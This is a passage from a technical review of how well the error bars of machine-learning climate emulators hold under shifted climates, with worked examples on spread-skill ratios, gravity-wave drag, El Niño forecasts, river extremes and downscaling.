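*No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an emulator on one season and testing it on another. The physical laws are the same in both seasons, while temperature, humidity and cloud differ. Most groups have no library of simulated climates, but they can use this test because every record contains winters and summers.

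Researchers first checked whether a model that predicts well in a new season also predicts well in a changed climate. They used up to 200 small neural networks that predict monthly rainfall from temperature, water vapour and the height of a pressure level. They trained one copy of each network on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, then trained another copy on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the networks with smaller errors in the new season also tended to have smaller errors in the later period. In the fourth, recent climate change was too weak to separate good networks from bad ones.

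They then tested seven kinds of network that emulate small-scale processes such as clouds and convection. Summer rain may simply be harder to predict than winter rain, so they divided each error by that of a network trained on the test season:

relative error = (error in summer after training on winter) / (error in summer after training on summer)

If the errors are 6 and 4, the relative error is 1.5, so the change of season increases the error by 50%. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained 336 networks, covering each season in each of four regions with three random seeds. Relative error generally rose with the energy distance between the two seasons' inputs, the same measure that PRESCRIBE approximates for cells. The trend held across regions and network types, with exceptions for some outputs.

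A physical formula with only 38 adjustable parameters held up best when the season changed, but it was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. A network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies was more robust than the other networks and much more accurate than the formula in the original season.

These tests measure accuracy but don't check error bars. The same split could test error bars with no extra effort, by counting how many summer outcomes fall inside the intervals of an emulator trained on winter. An emulator that fails this test is unlikely to have reliable intervals in a warmer climate. Passing would be weaker evidence, because carbon dioxide hardly changes between January and July, so the test can't show whether an emulator has confused the effect of carbon dioxide with that of a warmer sea.

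### When the reference is another model

Nobody can measure coverage in the uniform-warming experiment, because nobody has observed the climate with an ocean that is 4 K warmer everywhere. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that their warmed runs have "no definitive ground truth". They compare these runs with AM4, the atmosphere model in GFDL-CM4. Zhang also used AM4, so the two studies are not independent checks on the right answer.

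How much this matters depends on the quantity. Extra warming over land has a physical explanation and appears reliably in physical models, so an emulator that cools the land is almost certainly wrong. Physical models disagree about how clouds will change the amount of reflected sunlight, so a moderate departure from AM4 there may be an error in the emulator, in AM4, or in both. Even perfectly calibrated intervals from an emulator trained on one physical model would leave out that model's own errors.

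Climate scientists have already been overconfident for a related reason. They tried to narrow the range of *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles, by comparing physical models. Models with higher sensitivity also tend to show faster warming since the 1970s. The observed warming was fairly slow, which seemed to rule out high sensitivities. This method, called an *emergent constraint*, inspired the seasonal test of Stanley-Clamp and colleagues.

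Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues showed in 2024 why those limits were too tight, in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints on climate sensitivity*. Physical models do not reproduce the observed pattern of sea-surface warming. When the researchers imposed that pattern, even models with high sensitivity lost energy to space efficiently enough to be consistent with the slow warming. The observed record therefore allows a wider range of sensitivities than the earlier studies found, including higher values.

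Suppose that doubling carbon dioxide traps an extra 4 watts per square metre, and that under the recent warming pattern the planet loses 2 more watts per square metre for each kelvin of warming. The implied sensitivity is 4/2, or 2 K. If the pattern later changes and the loss falls to 1 watt per square metre per kelvin, the eventual warming is 4 K. An interval based on the recent pattern could be very narrow around 2 K and exclude the 4 K outcome.

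Recent warming was related to sensitivity across the models, but the Earth was not exchangeable with them, meaning it could not be treated as one more draw from the same distribution. Adding more models with the same wrong warming pattern would not have fixed this. The uniform-warming test can't detect this kind of problem either, because it imposes the same warming everywhere.

### Solar geoengineering

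One proposed way to cool the planet is to add reflective particles to the stratosphere. None of the evaluations above include this intervention, so they provide no evidence that an emulator's error bars would be calibrated for it. Clyne and colleagues suggest adding simulations of stratospheric aerosols to the training data, partly to separate effects that their emulator currently mixes together.

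Their emulator reproduced the overall effect of past aerosols on global temperature without having been trained on that experiment. But its aerosol input is the total amount above each square metre of ground, with no information about height. It would receive the same input for sulfate sprayed into the stratosphere as for an equal amount of pollution near the surface, although the two can have different effects on climate. Repeating the run with new noise could not reveal the difference, because every run would use the same incomplete input.

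## Does ensemble spread keep pace with error as the climate warms?

Repeated runs of one emulator differ mostly in their weather, so their spread could hardly have shown that the emulator's response to warming was wrong. Other researchers have varied the network itself and compared spread with error, both in the training climate and outside it. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies tested different things.

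### Reading a spread-skill plot

Weather forecasters check ensembles with a *spread-skill plot*. They sort predictions into groups with similar spread, then plot the root-mean-square error of the ensemble average in each group against the group's average spread. If the ensemble represents every source of error, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that the spread understates the error.

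Suppose an ensemble predicts daily rainfall in millimetres:

| Share of predictions | Average spread | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 4 | 8 |

In the largest of the three groups, the ensemble's spread equals its error. In the other two, the error is 1.5 times and twice the spread, so the spread ranks the predictions correctly by error but increasingly underestimates the error as it grows.

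The *spread-skill ratio* is the average spread divided by the typical error over all predictions. Here it is 1.5/2.98, or 0.50. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is under-dispersed.

The single ratio of spread to error can be misleading, since 70% of these predictions were well calibrated. The formula also divides a plain average of the spread by a root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large values. Even if error matched spread in all three groups, the ratio would be 0.85 rather than 1. Averaging the variances before taking the root avoids this problem, but not every study does so.

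### Gravity waves with four times the carbon dioxide

Gravity waves are ripples in the air that rise from storms, weather fronts and mountains, and alter the wind where they break. Most are too small for a climate model's grid, so the model estimates their drag on the wind with approximate formulas. In *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations*, Sun, Pahlavan and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on six years of simulated pre-industrial climate to reproduce one climate model's formulas. They tested the networks on two later years of that climate and on a simulation with four times the carbon dioxide and a sea surface 4 K warmer.

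They compared a Bayesian network, a dropout network and a *variational autoencoder*, which compresses its inputs into a few numbers with random variation. One part of the autoencoder reconstructs the inputs from these numbers, while another predicts the drag. Each method made 1,000 predictions per case. In the pre-industrial climate, the spread-skill ratios were:

| Source of the waves | Bayesian network | Dropout | Variational autoencoder |
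|---|---|---|---|
| Storms (convective waves) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Weather fronts (frontal waves) | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

These ratios average standard deviations rather than variances, which may cause part of the shortfall because most drags are near zero and a few are very large. The spread-skill plots largely avoid this problem and show only slight overconfidence for convective waves. For all three methods, error tended to be larger where spread was larger, so a user could have used the spread to discard the least reliable predictions.

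In the warmer climate, the relationship between spread and error hardly changed for frontal waves, especially with the Bayesian and dropout networks. For convective waves, these two networks made much larger errors at the same spread, and Sun and colleagues call them "confidently wrong". The autoencoder's errors at a given spread grew less, and its uncertainty rose considerably. Sun and colleagues show this comparison only in a chart and give no spread-skill ratio for the warmer climate, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

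An ordinary network without error bars lost accuracy mainly on convective waves. Its R² for these waves fell from 0.93 to 0.79, and for the strongest 0.1% of drags it fell from 0.72 to 0.36. For frontal waves, R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

The formulas were the same in both climates, and the networks received the same inputs as the formulas, so this was purely a covariate shift. The main change was in the heating of the air by storms, which sets off convective waves. Among the most extreme cases, its average Mahalanobis distance from the training data was 3.6 times as large in the warmer climate, compared with 1.1 times for the variable that sets off frontal waves. Temperature shifted more in the frontal data (1.5) than in the convective data (1.2), yet the networks for frontal waves still worked well. How far the inputs move is therefore a poor warning unless the analyst also knows which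 inputs matter for the prediction.

### El Niño forecasts in a warmer century

McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulations of the Pacific. For each of the next 24 months, each network predicted which of four categories the ocean would be in, ranging from La Niña (the cool phase) to El Niño. One ensemble trained only on the years 1850 to 1949 and made forecasts through 2098 under a high-emissions scenario.

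In an ensemble that had not trained on the future climate, errors began to grow in the first half of this century, and disagreement between the networks rose from about 2040. Errors and disagreement both rose less in an ensemble that had also trained on the future climate. Disagreement was therefore larger in the ensemble without that training, as it should be.

By contrast, for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the networks' own estimates of the outcome's randomness fell slightly as their accuracy declined. Averaged over all 24 months, these estimates hardly changed, so a user who relied on them would have had no warning that the forecasts were getting worse.

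The networks' disagreement did not show how large their errors would be, though. Disagreement grew most for forecasts of the next few months, while errors grew relatively more for forecasts five to ten months ahead. Disagreement also rose by similar amounts whatever the ocean's starting state, although accuracy fell most for forecasts that began during La Niña. Like any ensemble spread, it leaves out errors that all the networks share.

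An earlier study also found that ensembles help more as the climate warms. González-Abad and Baño-Medina (2023), in *Deep Ensembles to Improve Uncertainty Quantification of Statistical Downscaling Models*, trained ten networks on 1980–2002 to predict local temperatures in the western United States, using a regional climate model's simulation as the truth. On summer days, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained more of the true values than a single network's did. The average advantage grew from 4% in 2006–2040 to 11% in 2071–2100. Some of this advantage came from better central predictions, because the single network was too cool in summer. The comparison doesn't show that the ensemble's coverage was close to 95%.

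### Why the two studies disagree

The gravity-wave and El Niño studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Gravity waves | El Niño |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The state of a column of air, including its warming | Ocean and wind anomalies, with the average warming removed |
| Target | Drag at 70 heights | One of four categories |
| Unavoidable randomness | Almost none | Large, especially many months ahead |
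| Ensemble | Random variants of one trained network | 100 separately trained networks |
| Shift | Abrupt, with storm heating far outside its usual range | Gradual, mainly in how much conditions vary |
| Question | Is the error at a given spread still the same? | Does average disagreement rise as errors grow? |

The studies may conflict partly because they test different things, and both could be right about the same ensemble. Suppose warming raises an ensemble's spread from 1 to 1.5 and its typical error from 1 to 3. The ensemble would pass the El Niño test because its spread rose with its error, but it would fail the gravity-wave test because its spread-skill ratio fell from 1 to 0.5.

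The method probably matters too. A dropout network makes all its predictions from one set of weights. Sun and colleagues also centred their Bayesian network's prior on the weights of a network they had already trained, so its samples may have stayed close to that solution. In *Simulating Atmospheric Processes in Earth System Models and Quantifying Uncertainties*, Behrens, Beucler and colleagues (2024) emulated clouds and turbulence and found that, even without a change of climate, several separately trained networks gave a better spread than dropout did.

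Their results are also a reason for caution about the autoencoder, because a similar network had too little spread until they added extra noise, whose size they tuned. The gravity-wave autoencoder may have done well partly because of its settings, and Sun and colleagues say tuning could reduce the differences between the three methods.

The type of target may also matter. If the true drag is larger than almost any in the training data, all versions of a network can underestimate it by similar amounts and still agree. When the target is one of four categories, small differences in how networks extrapolate can shift probability between categories, so disagreement may be easier to see.

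Neither study tried the other's method on its own problem, so the evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Training a deep ensemble on the gravity-wave data would show whether the method was the cause.

### Rivers above their record

River flow predictions can be tested against measurements rather than simulations. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) trained ten networks to predict daily flow in 269 river catchments in western Canada from rainfall, temperature and terrain. The training data ended in 2005, and the test covered 2013 to 2022. They divided the standard deviation of the errors by the ensemble spread, with a small correction for having only ten networks. The result is roughly the inverse of the spread-skill ratio, so 1 is ideal and larger numbers mean more overconfidence.

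| Days sorted by | Lowest tenth | Fifth tenth | Ninth tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted flow | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Measured flow | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

Gallant and Wilson summarize the errors as about twice the ensemble spread at ordinary flows and up to four times the spread at the highest flows. When the results are sorted by predicted flow, however, the errors are already more than three times the spread in the middle of the range.

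On the 603 catchment-days when a river exceeded the highest flow in its training record, the factor was about 18. If errors were normal and centred on zero, a 90% interval based on that spread would cover only 7% of outcomes. The factor of 18 overstates the problem for someone reading a forecast, though. A day counts as extreme partly because the river rose more than predicted, which nobody knows in advance. Measurements of extreme flows are also less certain. The factor of 4.3 is more relevant to a forecast of high flow.

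Each network predicts a single number, so the spread leaves out randomness in the river and measurement errors. This causes some of the gap at every flow. Gallant and Wilson therefore put more weight on the growth of the factor than on its size. Even the growth may partly reflect noisier outcomes at high flows.

The spread was much better at ranking predictions by error. Discarding the 10% of catchment-days with the largest spread reduced the typical error on the rest to 29% of its original value, while a perfect ranking would have reduced it to 14%. However, discarding the days with the highest predicted flow instead reduced it to 35%, so the spread was informative largely because it was larger when the river was high.

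Over most of the range, error grew roughly as the spread to the power of 1.3, so a spread ten times as large went with an error about 20 times as large. Multiplying every spread by the same number would therefore not correct the intervals, because a factor that was right for a small spread would leave intervals about half as wide as necessary at ten times that spread.

None of these extremes is an intervention, and the study included only rivers without dams. If someone built a dam, the ten networks would receive the same rainfall, temperature and terrain as before, and would probably agree on the flow from before the dam. Extremes can still test whether spread grows with error when inputs move beyond the usual range, which is one requirement for predicting interventions. If an ensemble fails this test on natural extremes, there is little reason to trust its spread when an intervention pushes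 the inputs even further. An ensemble that passes could still miss the effect of the dam without its spread growing, because the dam leaves the inputs unchanged.

### When the input is already wrong

Local planners often need more detail than an emulator produces. *Downscaling* adds this detail, but the downscaling model's input contains the emulator's errors. *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution* (Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) refined global maps from a resolution of about 300 km to 28 km using two *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into plausible detailed maps. The conditional model received the coarse map as an input during training. The guided model was trained only on detailed maps, and a separate calculation steered it towards the coarse map.

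Both models trained on 2000–2009. Guan and colleagues tested them on 2010–2018, using either a coarsened version of the reference data ("clean") or an emulator's output. The table shows the spread-skill ratios:

| Variable | Conditional, clean | Conditional, emulator | Guided, clean | Guided, emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| East–west wind | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
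| North–south wind | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Rain | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

All 16 ratios are well below 1, so neither model was well calibrated even with clean inputs from the recent climate. The effect of the emulator's errors is less clear, because some ratios fell and others rose.

The clean and emulator columns may report different quantities. A second score, which measures the error of the whole predicted distribution, was better with the emulator's input in seven of eight comparisons. That would be surprising if both tests scored predictions of the weather at particular times, because a freely running emulator can't reproduce it. The emulator tests may instead have compared long-term averages, for which both error and spread are much smaller.

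Errors in the coarse map can make the spread too narrow because every run shares them. If the map is 2 K too warm over a region, new random noise changes the local detail but not the regional error. In the guided model, the spread also depends on how strongly the calculation pulls each run towards the coarse map, and the researchers did not vary this setting systematically.

Input errors aren't interventions, but they matter here because predictions of interventions often pass through several models. A downscaling model for a warmer climate would take its input from an emulator whose response to warming may already be wrong. The spread of the downscaling runs could include that error only if they started from the coarse maps of several different emulators.

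### One month from the new climate

Sun and colleagues reduced the gravity-wave errors by retraining part of the network on a small amount of data from the warmer climate, a technique known as *transfer learning*. They kept most of the weights fixed and retrained only the first hidden layer on 30 days of the warmer simulation. The table shows R² for convective waves from the ordinary network:

| Network and climate | All drags | Strongest 0.1% |
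|---|---|---|
| Original, pre-industrial climate | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Original, warmer climate | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| One layer retrained, warmer climate | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Giving rare, strong drags more weight during retraining raised the last figure to 0.68. Retraining the last layer instead helped only slightly, possibly because warming had changed the inputs but not the formulas, so the network mainly had to adjust how it processed the inputs.

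One month provides only about 1% as much data as the original simulation, but that is still about 13 million columns of air, because the climate model saved its state eight times a day at 55,296 locations. Many of these columns are nearly identical to their neighbours, and a single month contains few of the strongest waves.

The researchers could also easily get correct drag values, because the climate model could calculate the drag under any conditions they chose to simulate. For a planned dam on a river, the equivalent data would not exist until after the dam was built, unless a similar river already had a dam. Engineers could simulate the dam, but the retrained network would then learn the simulation's errors.

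Retraining also made the networks with error bars more accurate, but Sun and colleagues did not report whether the spread matched the remaining errors. Smaller errors would be closer to the spread if the spread stayed the same, but retraining could also shrink it. Repeating the spread-skill plot with a different month of the warmer simulation would show whether they match. Random hours held out from the retraining month would be too easy a test, as random folds were for the biomass map.
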